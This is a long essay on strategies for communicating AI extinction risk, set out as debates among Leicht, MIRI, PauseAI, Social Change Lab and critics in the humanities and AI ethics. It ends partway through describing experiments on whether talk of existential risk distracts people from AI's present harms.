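In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told advocates and their funders to drop the idea of a popular movement. He wrote it two weeks before Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. By building a movement he meant making large numbers of people care about AI safety and organising them to press policymakers. He observed that most people who want AI regulation want it for reasons other than fear of losing control of AI. Organisers would therefore have to recruit them through other worries, such as jobs, the environment or dislike of technology companies, and keep the message simple.

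Such a movement would soon ask for the wrong things, because useful policies change as the technology does. Leicht's examples are a pause at the level of GPT-4 and rules for any model whose training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The training threshold misses systems that gain much of their ability from computation they do while answering. A small group of experts can change its demands quickly, but volunteers commit themselves to a demand, and giving it up can feel like betrayal.

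Leicht contrasted this with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one demand. One of Leicht's readers replied that the same coalition had since reassembled under the same leader, now complaining that elites had thwarted Brexit. So movements can change their demands, although the reader doubted that this would produce good policy. Some demands, such as "Don't build superintelligence," also last longer because they don't specify a number of operations, though officials would still need some such test to enforce them.

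The movement would also struggle to tell whether it was succeeding. Road-safety campaigners can count deaths, which lets them move from seat belts to car design to speed limits without losing their purpose, but nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction. Some apparent successes may do harm, for example if companies stop releasing their most advanced models but keep using them internally. Leicht is right about this, but the problem is just as bad for experts. An official who adopts the ideal policy can't see the risk fall either, so the argument favours addressing a narrow audience only if experts are better at reading indirect signs.

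More popular causes might then take over the movement. If its leaders can't explain what members should do next about extinction, members who joined over jobs or corporate power will supply their own answers. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to AGI development, told Transformer that his group welcomes people with any worry about AI provided they agree on the remedy. Leicht doubts that the agreement would hold. In a 2026 interview, ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, he pointed out that people worried about jobs mainly want companies to stop deploying AI. They may not mind if companies keep developing stronger systems in private, so stopping deployment alone would do little for people who fear losing control of AI.

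Whether a takeover of the movement happens is a question of fact, but how much it matters depends on values. Someone who ranks extinction above every other concern will think the movement has strayed from its purpose, while a member who joined out of concern about jobs may think it has started to represent its members.

Leicht also argues that funded campaigns can discredit public support that already exists. He credits genuine public hostility with helping to defeat a proposed ban on state AI laws in the Senate in 2025. Politicians treat such hostility as a sample of a wider mood, because if 5,000 people complain unprompted, many more probably feel the same. But 5,000 people recruited by a funded group may represent only themselves. Once opponents trace the money, officials can dismiss all the complaints, including the genuine ones, as astroturf, a campaign made to look spontaneous. According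 to Leicht, senior Trump administration officials were already watching where safety funding went.

A politician who distrusts the callers can commission a poll, since organisers can't choose who is in a random sample. But a poll is better at showing what people think about an issue than whether they care enough to vote on it, so a poll only partly replaces the evidence Leicht fears losing.

John Sherman, who explains AI risk to a general audience on YouTube, objected angrily that he had come to the subject from outside and that people believe their neighbours far more than experts. Leicht answered that he had nothing against people getting involved of their own accord, only against strategic efforts to involve them. He added that if Sherman was right about the public, nobody needed to build a movement. Leicht's standard is hard to meet. British abolitionism had popular support, but, as Transformer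 noted, a small number of people started it and lobbied lawmakers at the same time.

Finally, Leicht expects moderates to take the blame for extremists. He concedes that insiders and the public are far apart. Only a small expert audience knows the argument for AI safety in any detail, so most people would first hear of it through whichever protest made the news. He accepts research suggesting that radical activists can help moderates if the public sees the two as clearly distinct, but he doubts the public would see them that way, because they probably share donors. The gap between insiders and the public remained in September 2026, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that most people found AI only modestly useful, like a cleverer Google search, while many of the people building it worried that it could destroy humanity. Leicht's opponents can use the same gap to argue that specialists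 who stay quiet let the protesters make the first impression.

Leicht recommends narrow groups instead of a movement. Each group should be able to honestly claim to speak for a particular constituency. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated sexual images of children. Similar groups could represent workers or artists. They would be harder to take over because each has its own specific cause, and the public would not blame AI safety organisations for their mistakes. The drawback is that these groups are united by causes other than catastrophic risk. They can be allies on a particular issue, but a law that protects artists' copyright may do nothing to keep a superintelligence under control.

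### The fidelity model

Effective altruists had already seen a simplified version of their ideas reach the public. In *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, Vaughan (2017) explained why the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, had turned away from mass media. Fidelity is how much of an idea survives as it passes from person to person. Vaughan judged channels by how many ideas they can convey, how much nuance they allow, whether the setting helps people change their minds, and whether the speaker can adjust to feedback.

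Vaughan's main example was "earning to give", the advice that some people should take a well-paid job and donate much of their salary. The argument depends on conditions, such as whether someone else would have done the job anyway and whether the person is better suited to earning money than to charity work. In a long conversation, a speaker can explain these conditions and answer objections, such as that some banks do harm. A headline has room for only one claim, and its writer never finds out how the reader understood it. One article was headlined "Join Wall Street. Save the world.", and someone who saw only that would think effective altruists wanted everyone to become a banker.

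The headline still reaches many more people, but whether that makes it the better choice depends on how much harm distorted versions do. As an invented example, suppose an advocate can spend a week on either 20 long conversations, 16 of which convey the idea accurately, or an interview with 100,000 readers, 5 percent of whom understand the idea. The interview leaves 5,000 people with an accurate version and 95,000 with a distorted one. If distorted versions are harmless, the interview is far better. If 19 misinformed readers do as much harm as one well-informed reader does good, the interview does no net good (95,000 / 19 = 5,000), and the conversations are the better choice.

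The model therefore depends on how much harm a half-understood idea does, and Cotton-Barratt's *How valuable is movement growth?* gives a reason to expect some. He models how much people know about an idea and how favourably they feel towards it. Publicity that makes an idea better known but not better liked can bring in supporters at first but reduce the number who might ever join. In 2017 he added that the ideal community might be quite small for some problems, because extra people make coordination harder for those best placed to contribute. Global poverty, by contrast, benefits from more supporters even when the community is large. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* accordingly favours local groups, meetings in person and detailed research, and concentrates on people who are already well disposed.

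*Why we're getting the Fidelity Model wrong* accepts most of this but rejects the conclusion that an organisation should stay off social media. Its author, who had advised politicians on using social media, compares staying off it to meeting someone who has already heard about you from a third person and knows only an "almost you". People will discuss an idea online whether or not its originators take part, and if the originators are absent, nobody corrects the distorted version that others supply. Yudkowsky gave the same reason in 2000 for not relying on silence. The invented numbers should therefore be compared with what readers would have learned without the interview. If the 95,000 readers would have picked up a worse version elsewhere, the interview did them no harm.

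### Keeping an issue out of politics

Leicht's *Seductive Salience* (2026) focuses on policies where a nearly right version can be worse than none. He thinks public attention gives politicians the will to act but makes the details hard to control, because they attach AI to whatever their voters already resent. He accepts this for some policies. Congress won't redistribute income on a large scale to people who lose their jobs to AI unless voters demand it, and a coalition that agrees on little else can still block a bill. But he counts international treaties and rules for the most advanced AI systems among the policies where a nearly right version can be worse than none. Strict limits on releasing models, for example, may lead companies to keep the strongest ones for internal use, where thieves could still steal them or the company could lose control of them. He wants policymakers to settle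 such rules before voters take an interest, and thinks that both industry and its critics have enough money to persuade politicians to talk about something else for a while.

Events in 2026 partly support him. The Trump administration had publicly committed itself to leaving AI alone, but it intervened abruptly after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how well AI could find security flaws. Leicht told ChinaTalk that alarmed banks contacted the Treasury and that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, became closely involved. No popular movement brought about the intervention. However, by Leicht's account, officials designed the policy too much around hacking. Early access to a model lets defenders fix their software before the model is released, but nobody can stockpile vaccines against every pathogen that a similar model for biology might find. He thought the government had overreacted because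 it had built up so little expertise beforehand. Officials had not used the years that low public attention had given them to prepare.

Companies may also refuse to compromise while the public isn't paying attention. Leicht replies that advocates of regulation are well funded and have good access in Washington, unlike the small charities that once fought tobacco companies. But he grants that if the industry opposes every rule, its critics have a rational motive to appeal to the public.

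Sherman's strongest objection was about rights. He asked how Leicht dared to suggest that a small group in San Francisco should decide who knows and talks about the greatest risk to other people's families. Evidence about polarisation can't refute this objection, because Sherman would still hold it if experts made better policy on their own. Leicht writes that the democratic worry keeps him up too. He answers that elected representatives may try to find a solution first, at least until the next presidential election, and that voters can then judge them on their record. But voters can only do that if they can see the results and survive the mistakes. Leicht himself argues that nobody can see the risk of extinction fall, and he told ChinaTalk that most loss-of-control scenarios frightening enough to make people act would be catastrophes.

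## The case for addressing the general public

John Sherman's argument from rights doesn't depend on outreach changing any laws. Most advocates of public outreach agree with it but usually add practical arguments. They say that specialists who keep quiet let others define the issue, that politicians need voters to give them a reason to act, and that private lobbying has already failed.

### The right to know and the right to a say

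In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the argument from consent, which builds on such admissions, people who knowingly expose others to serious danger normally owe them a warning and often need their permission. By that standard, AI companies owe nearly everyone alive a warning and need their permission, and specialists who share their worries only with officials are partly at fault too.

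In April 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* ("normies" is slang for ordinary people) reported a version of this argument from Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI. Singh grew up in India and doubts that a group without people like him could find a solution that benefits him. His complaint is hard to satisfy because Americans voting in an election can't consent on behalf of Indians, and a superintelligence that escaped control would affect India too.

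Warning people satisfies their right to know, but their right to a say also requires a way to refuse. Anyone who argues from consent also has to accept the public's decision. If a well-informed public chose to risk superintelligence for the sake of new medicines, Sherman's objection would lose most of its force, but people who oppose superintelligence because they think it would kill everyone would still oppose it.

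The argument from consent also limits what campaigners may say. A campaigner who fears extinction but talks about jobs, because jobs win more support, hasn't warned anyone about extinction. Campaigners who take consent seriously would also have to mention that experts disagree about the danger, even though this makes their message less catchy.

### Who fills the silence

Transformer argues that the AI safety field deliberately excluded the public. Researchers wrote long posts for one another and met executives and officials in private, partly because they feared that attention would start a race to build superintelligence. The article concedes that this fear was reasonable, since Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014 and helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. But the article also blames the field's silence for leaving a vacuum that industry lobbyists, populist politicians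 and radicalised individuals have since filled. Singh said that most people's response to AI safety advocates is "Who are you guys?"

Some insiders had made similar complaints. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 experts, among other things, what mistakes the movement had made. According to Transformer, their main complaints were that it argued too theoretically and was too insular. Richard Ngo, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, said that outsiders struggle to tell the movement's stated motives from a wish for power, since both often lead to the same behaviour. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, thought the public would suspect something had gone wrong if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. The interviews show only who raised a point, not how many of the others would have disagreed.

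In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, the originator of ControlAI's campaign writes that most laypeople and policymakers have never heard of AGI or extinction risk, while most advocacy groups behave as if the hard part were persuasion. If he is right, specialists mainly need to explain these ideas. Their task is harder if people have already heard about AI from someone else, because specialists then have to compete with that person's account.

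Transformer's claim that silence caused the vacuum is weaker than it looks. *Superintelligence* was hardly silence, and it reached people who went on to build the technology. The article also connects the vacuum with an attack on Sam Altman's house in April 2026, but it reports that the man police arrested had posted 34 messages on the chat server of PauseAI, an organised campaign group. The lobbyists had money at stake and would presumably have gone to Washington whatever the researchers did. Specialists who speak publicly add another account, but may not displace the existing ones.

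### Giving politicians a reason

Alex McCoy, who builds alliances on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that whichever organised constituencies turn up will shape the result. He thinks the AI safety movement needs allies with power of their own, because he doesn't think it can match the industry's money and influence by being persuasive.

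*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that public outreach can change AI policy by making voters care more about the issue. When voters don't rank an issue highly, officials and organised interests mostly decide it. With a strong technology lobby and a sympathetic Trump administration, the likely result is faster AI development with few limits. If enough voters start to care, politicians have a reason to resist the lobby. As evidence, the paper cites campaigns on civil rights, climate and gun rights, and a count of nearly 300 American interest groups credited with a policy change since 1945. That count leaves out the groups that failed, so it can't show how likely a new campaign is to succeed.

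People with other concerns about AI have reached the same conclusion. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, had concentrated on government policy, but its co-director Amba Kak says in the institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy* that policy will fail "unless power is built from below", and that people have to see AI as something that affects their material lives.

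Leicht replies that many policies would satisfy voters who want AI regulation without making AI much safer.

Advocates of outreach answer that private work with governments and AI companies has already been tried, and that its gains, such as Biden's executive order, did not last. Safety researchers inside the companies won computing power for their work, but Transformer reports concerns about "safetywashing", in which companies use that work to look careful while building stronger systems as fast as before. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who came from environmental policy, compares trusting AI companies with trusting Exxon on the climate. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites a February 2026 survey in which leaders of the field put advocacy, policy and governance first, though much of that work can be done in private.

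The loss of the order doesn't show that a popular movement would have protected it, since movements lose elections too. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against a ban on state AI laws is better evidence, but Leicht thinks public hostility worked there because nobody had organised it.

### MIRI changes course

MIRI has changed its audience more than any other group in the field. By its own account, its founders wanted to build smarter-than-human AI quickly because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to believe this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, the problem of making such an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities interested in existential risk and clear reasoning. It then focused on technical research, first on theories of how an ideal agent would reason and, from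 2017, on work closer to engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who led the institute, wrote that the newer research had "largely failed".

For most of those two decades, MIRI aimed its outreach at people who might do technical work. In 2023 its leaders changed their minds. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better than some of them had expected, which suggested that research had less time left. They were also surprised by how seriously the public took the subject and how sensibly many non-specialists responded. In March 2023 TIME published Yudkowsky's call for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, and it was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, also warned of the danger in public. Later that year the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened a forum on AI by asking the guests for their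 "p(doom)", their estimated probability of catastrophe.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It described policy work as "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to succeed.

Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed in a footnote to the announcement. She thought MIRI was better at research, and that government scientists, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies needed technical evidence more than the public needed philosophical arguments. One commenter estimated that 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, which seemed too few to justify giving up. Another feared that if alignment research later appeared to make progress, MIRI would lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. A third replied that if MIRI was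 wrong, people ought to trust it less. This is fair to the public, but MIRI's allies would probably lose credibility too.

Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, published the details of its plan in May 2024. MIRI would try to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Until they agreed, it would ask them to build an "off-switch", meaning agreements and controls on computing power that would let them stop later. MIRI still hopes that people will build smarter-than-human AI once they know how to do it safely. Officials remained the main audience, but MIRI also wanted to reach the public, because elected politicians want to please their constituents, and technical readers, because they could hold its arguments to a high standard.

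Several people had advised Duleba to stay inside the Overton window, the range of ideas considered respectable in politics, and not to lose credibility by seeming weird. She replied that MIRI wanted to "shatter" the window. Many organisations were already taking the more diplomatic approach, and she said many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI but gave the public a watered-down version of their views. She also thought audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them, and that only the full message would lead to action as drastic as a shutdown.

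Her last reason depends heavily on MIRI's view of AI. If only a worldwide halt can prevent extinction, winning new transparency rules achieves very little, so it doesn't matter that a softer message would have won them sooner. Someone who thinks such rules reduce the danger should prefer whichever message gets more of them passed. Much of the disagreement about tone therefore comes from disagreement about how hard alignment is.

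MIRI declined to organise protests and wanted a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky. It planned a new website, an online reference and a short book for general readers, which became *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Howe writes in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that the team began the year with two people and hired three more, who disagreed with the senior staff about how readers think. The senior staff knew many ways in which clever people misread the argument, while the new writers had experience teaching difficult ideas to ordinary audiences. Each group often doubted that the other's approach would work. The work was slow, and the website missed its planned launch. But the team began testing messages on people, which neither Yudkowsky nor Broderick had done when they argued about feigned disbelief in 2000.

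### Social Change Lab and the climate example

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest and social movements, has made the most developed case for a movement on AI. Its report *AI is on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) describes the existing groups as small, concentrated in rich countries, and split between people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction. The report argues that movements suit AI because the technology changes quickly and affects so much at once. Movements could press companies and officials to show the caution that the public already wants.

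In *Where is the AI safety movement?* (Waging Nonviolence, 2025), a member of the organisation described what such a movement needs. People must share a grievance, but in 2025 most liked ChatGPT more than they feared it. The movement needs leaders with a story to tell, but Hinton's warning had dropped out of the news. It also needs money and a political opening. The industry had far more money, but some governments were becoming more willing to regulate it. Movements also often grow after a shocking event, as the anti-nuclear movement did after Chernobyl.

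The article points out that such events rarely create a movement from nothing, but amplify one that already exists. So even if voters will care about AI only after it has done serious harm, as some think, somebody has to organise beforehand. Leicht's worry that such an event might itself be a catastrophe still applies.

The article's examples of successful resistance support a narrower conclusion, that workers can win concessions when their employers need them. Hollywood writers and actors won protections by going on strike, and Google's staff made the company leave a Pentagon drone project by walking out. Both groups had leverage that the general public lacks. The article also attributes San Francisco's ban on facial recognition to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, whom the technology misidentified. But the city passed its ban in 2019, before Detroit police arrested Williams in January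 2020.

Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the report, told Transformer that AI campaigners could learn from the variety of the climate movement. Some climate groups try to change how everyone thinks, while others buy shares in energy companies or campaign for particular candidates. They disagree constantly but share the goal of slowing global warming. Rogers wasn't sure that striking writers, neighbours of data centres and extinction researchers could find a common goal, though she thought regular meetings might help.

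Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI, expected such an alliance to fill up with passionate people who misunderstood the problem. His example was data centres' water use, on which safety researchers and other critics of AI rarely agree. Rogers thinks that technical people underestimate the public. De Simone wants to copy most of what the climate movement did but avoid its polarisation, though it is unclear whether a movement can choose to avoid it.

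### Which message comes first

MIRI begins with extinction, which Trippenbach and colleagues think is a mistake. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and ignore dangers that have no connection to their own lives. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Jobs ranked first overall, children second and extinction last, although respondents aged 18 to 24 ranked extinction fourth.

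This test, like the British trial that also ranked extinction last, only compared messages with one another, so it can't show that even the top-ranked message would make anyone act. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected them with politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility.

Fear of death is also a doubtful explanation. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. People did not turn away from that story, though it was about death. They also discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that affected public opinion, and suggest that viewers could imagine the bombing because they remembered Hiroshima and the Second World War. So perhaps extinction fails as a message mainly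 when people can't picture how it would happen, and explaining that better might help.

McCoy and Sherman would start with what people already dislike about AI. Sherman fears extinction most, but believes "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He would approach and connect parents worried about chatbots, people who live near data centres, and office workers whose employers have brought in AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has tried something similar. Its head of communications, Ben Cumming, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that no other issue has Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders on the same side. All four, along with labour unions and a conservative think tank, endorsed a declaration that called for keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable.

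McCoy sees jobs, surveillance and data centres as symptoms of a larger problem, in which a group of unaccountable investors and executives is gathering enormous power. He thinks people who fear extinction have been fighting this problem all along. This is a good basis for a coalition, but unaccountable power and the risk of extinction are different problems. A government laboratory that answered fully to voters could still lose control of a superintelligence, and an unaccountable company might happen to build a safe one.

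The Transformer article advised putting the people most affected at the centre, which organisers on the left recommend because those people fight hardest. One reader objected that extinction affects everyone equally and that unemployment is a problem of governance, not safety. That may be right as a definition, but it gives unemployed graduates no reason to come to a meeting.

Coalition builders who correct an ally's mistaken complaint may lose the ally, but if they let it pass, they give up the candour that MIRI considers its main advantage. MIRI's approach has a different weakness, which is that people who hear only about extinction may believe the warning and still have no way to act on it. Sherman thinks this is the real obstacle. He told Transformer that the task is to convince people "that they can make a difference", not that superintelligence is bad.

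### Creators and neighbours

Other people in this camp care more about who delivers the message. Research on elections since the 1940s, which Trippenbach and colleagues cite, found that voters take their opinions largely from trusted people in their own communities. Sherman therefore wants "an army of surrogates who are regular people" to talk about AI where they live. But nobody controls what surrogates say. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to run its public engagement and parted with him about two weeks later over a podcast remark about burning down AI laboratories. He has since said he regrets the remark.

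Singh and Austin Chen started the Frame Fellowship to find popular communicators online. According to Singh's account, *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, the first group had 11 fellows, chosen from more than 150 applicants. They spent eight weeks in San Francisco in early 2026, with studio space, funding and advice from established YouTubers. They made over 260 pieces of content, which drew an estimated seven million views, an average of about 27,000 each. One fellow, Michaël Trazzi, organised a protest of more than 200 people outside three AI companies. A second group met from September to November 2026, and *Meet the fellows* describes its purpose as training credible communicators who use social media to educate people about AI.

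Singh hopes to build trust outside the AI safety community, but the fellowship brings content creators to San Francisco to spend weeks with that community. About 60 percent of the first group later received funding or contracts from organisations including ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. Viewers who learn this may trust the creators less, and the creators become less like the neighbours Sherman wants to recruit.

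In July 2026 MIRI helped fund a looser experiment. According to Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, nearly 60 creators lived for a month at a conference centre in Berkeley and had to post one short video every day. The organisers told them the videos needn't be about AI, because they wanted the creators to keep their own voices and audiences. The organisers also hoped that some creators would become famous and help in a future emergency. Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the videos and saw none that argued against taking extinction seriously, though the organisers said they would have welcomed one.

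The camp's most successful video about AI passed six million views. The science communicator Avisha NessAiver used it to debunk false claims about data centres' water use. The video gave a mass audience accurate information, and it also weakened a complaint that coalition builders might have used to recruit supporters.

CJ the X, a video essayist who advised MIRI and taught at the camp, doubted it could reach people who didn't already agree with its founders. He thought the founders had no moral argument that ordinary viewers would recognise, such as anger at billionaires or concern for families. He told them to give up control of the story, but wasn't convinced they were "willing to let go of being right". The founders have a reason to hesitate, since a popular but untrue story about AI would do little to help the public understand the danger.

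### Outreach on behalf of AI

When applications for the Berkeley camp opened, the investor Marc Andreessen called the movement behind it a "lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money". His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had finished running an eight-week course for content creators a couple of weeks earlier. The firm also backs Leading the Future, a pro-AI network of political committees. Data centre developers appeal to local residents. In Doña Ana County, New Mexico, residents received flyers promising investment and well-paid careers if they approved a $165 billion project.

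These campaigns use many of the same methods as the safety groups but need much less from their audience. MIRI wants governments to agree on a worldwide halt, which would take strong and lasting public pressure in several countries. Investors who oppose new rules win whenever a legislature does nothing, so they only need voters to be confused or bored. Companies also reach hundreds of millions of people through their products, which many users enjoy, and no campaigner can match that outreach.

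In 2023, some AI company chief executives signed a public statement asking the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority, but they continued to build and sell stronger systems. MIRI wants the public to make them stop building such systems.

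## The case against spreading singularity ideas at all

Leicht and Sherman disagree about who should hear about superintelligence, but both accept that somebody should. Other critics think the ideas themselves do damage, at least as enthusiasts and worried researchers usually present them. Many of these critics work in the humanities or in AI ethics, a field that focuses on how existing systems harm people.

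### Prophecy and history

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as Revelation. He noticed that the modern books had dropped God but kept much of the story. In the ancient texts, good people suffer in a corrupt world that God is about to end, after which the faithful receive glorified bodies and live for ever in a perfect kingdom. In the modern books, people suffer because their brains forget things and their bodies die, but technology is about to free them by copying their minds into machines, where they will live for ever beside simulations of the dead. Both sets of texts present the outcome as certain, either because God planned it or because evolution leads there.

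Geraci also traced how far the story had spread. A 2007 congressional report on nanotechnology discussed the singularity. In 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, which had more than 385,000 readers in the profession, ran a special report on it, though most contributors thought the singularity was centuries away or would never happen. In Geraci's survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30 percent had read at least one book of this kind.

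He wanted the public to recognise and debate the religious content of these ideas, "whether or not they are plausible", because the ideas affect what governments and companies fund. He didn't ask anyone to suppress them. He offered Japan as proof that other stories about machines are possible. Shinto priests often held ceremonies for robots when factories there first installed them, and this didn't require anyone to expect salvation from the machines.

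A resemblance to religion doesn't make a prediction false. Socialists and environmentalists also warn of a coming crisis and hope for a better world after it, and people still have to judge their claims one by one. Geraci's comparison doesn't refute any step of Chalmers's argument. It may explain why some readers believed Kurzweil on weak evidence, but it fits MIRI poorly, since MIRI doesn't guarantee anyone salvation and thinks people can still stop the project.

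The religious reading matters more if belief changes what people do. Hughes (2013), in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, asked why anyone would make sacrifices to redistribute wealth or cut carbon emissions if the Kingdom of Heaven were about to arrive. He was writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank sympathetic to human enhancement, and had surveyed its audience. Only 52 percent of those who supported "singularitarianism" held the belief that most resembles an apocalypse, that abrupt, cataclysmic worldwide change would come by 2050, compared with 31 percent of other respondents.

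Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, trace the same certainty to a view of history in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025). They go back to the historian Henry Adams, who saw that coal output kept doubling, extended the pattern to human thought, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Sceptics' forecasts from growth curves can fail too. Theodore Modis, a persistent critic of Kurzweil, holds that growth always levels off. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72 percent, but in the United States it has since passed 90 percent.

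Fisher and Severini conclude that anyone who forecasts the effects of AI must take a position on three questions that science can't settle. Can something non-biological be intelligent, and could we tell? How far ahead is it sensible to predict? Will innovation speed up, continue steadily or stall? They think people who expect AGI soon have more to justify, because that forecast depends on favourable answers to all three.

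The case against spreading singularity ideas sets too high a standard for them. Good's loop requires only that machines become good at designing machines, which people can observe, not that all of technology grow exponentially. Programmers can also lose their jobs to machines before philosophers agree on whether those machines are intelligent.

Their argument about consequences is stronger. If companies and governments believe that AGI is inevitable, each will try to build it first, which makes AGI more likely. That would be a reason not to spread the idea even if it were accurate, and OpenAI's origins give the argument some support. But the people in this race are executives, investors and officials, and most other people can't join it, so the argument counts more heavily against privately briefing the powerful than against telling the public.

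### No such thing as technology

Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at Berkeley, thought that talk of the singularity replaces political questions with ones nobody can vote on. In *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, Carrico (2013) argued that there is no technology in general, only particular tools that help some people and harm others. Progress, likewise, is always progress towards some end, and people disagree about ends. On this view, saying that "technology is accelerating" leaves out who gains and for what purpose, which makes the change sound inevitable.

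Like Geraci, Carrico thought the vocabulary of the singularity was theological. In *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology* (Carrico, 2007), he traced superintelligence to God's omniscience, superlongevity to omnipotence and superabundance to perfect goodness. He later said that each promise "abducted" an ordinary public concern, turning network security and usable software into a project to build a superior mind, access to healthcare into a project to defeat death, and welfare policy into a promise of plenty for all. As an example of the harm, he described US senators who quoted futurists on rising lifespans to support raising the retirement age, although the lifespans of people who work for a living were not rising nearly as fast.

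Carrico knew that the groups he attacked had few members. In *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?* (2007), he argued that their preference for experts over democratic debate, and for technical fixes over social reform, suited those already in power, who could adopt a milder version of it. His argument has held up well, and the Trump administration's rebranding of all AI as "Super Intelligence" is an extreme example of what he described.

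Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that people who protest against "AI" as though it were a single agent also reinforce the companies' hype, because the word doesn't refer to any one thing. This is awkward for coalition builders, who need one word that covers chatbots, data centres and superintelligence.

But Carrico's examples don't show that displacement happens. The senators may have wanted to raise the retirement age anyway and used the futurists as an excuse. Asking who gains and who loses, as he does, is the right way to judge a welfare algorithm, but it works less well for a superintelligence that escapes control, because everyone might lose.

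### The sales pitch

Critics in AI ethics and on the political left add that warnings of extinction are good advertising for AI. According to Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), insiders who say their product could end humanity are also saying that their work matters more than anything else and deserves unprecedented investment. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) argue in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* that doomers and boosters both believe that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable and will turn out well if people handle it properly.

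Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, describes more specifically what the companies gain. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says that their leaders present unreliable systems as all-knowing, then lobby to police themselves to avoid liability under existing law. She calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

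The investor Marc Andreessen has made a similar accusation. Fisher and Severini quote his 2023 complaint that some chief executives spread alarm because regulation would protect them from new competitors. Gebru, by contrast, thinks that talk of extinction helps companies escape the law. A company could try both to escape existing law and to obtain new laws it likes, but finding out whether it did requires checking what it lobbied for.

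Speakers' motives also vary. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 over his fears about AI, so his warnings are unlikely to be marketing for Google's products. MIRI wants governments to shut down the most advanced projects, which doesn't fit the account that Bender and her colleagues give. A self-interested warning can also be true. The argument is strongest as a claim about effects, because even a sincere warning may attract investors.

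The left is divided on this. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers of The Nation that recent reports of AI's destructive power were reason for fear and aggressive regulation. On that view, fear of AI is an argument against self-regulation.

### Does extinction distract people?

The most common objection is that talk of extinction draws limited attention away from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a similar warning from a House of Lords committee, which said that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers but accepted that catastrophe could not be ruled out. The paper adds that rich countries' fears about the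 future can hide harm that AI already does in poorer ones, such as misinformation in Kenya.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether this happens to individuals. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

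The researchers assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with opening lines, one group about existential risk, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, and ChatGPT rewrote them in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

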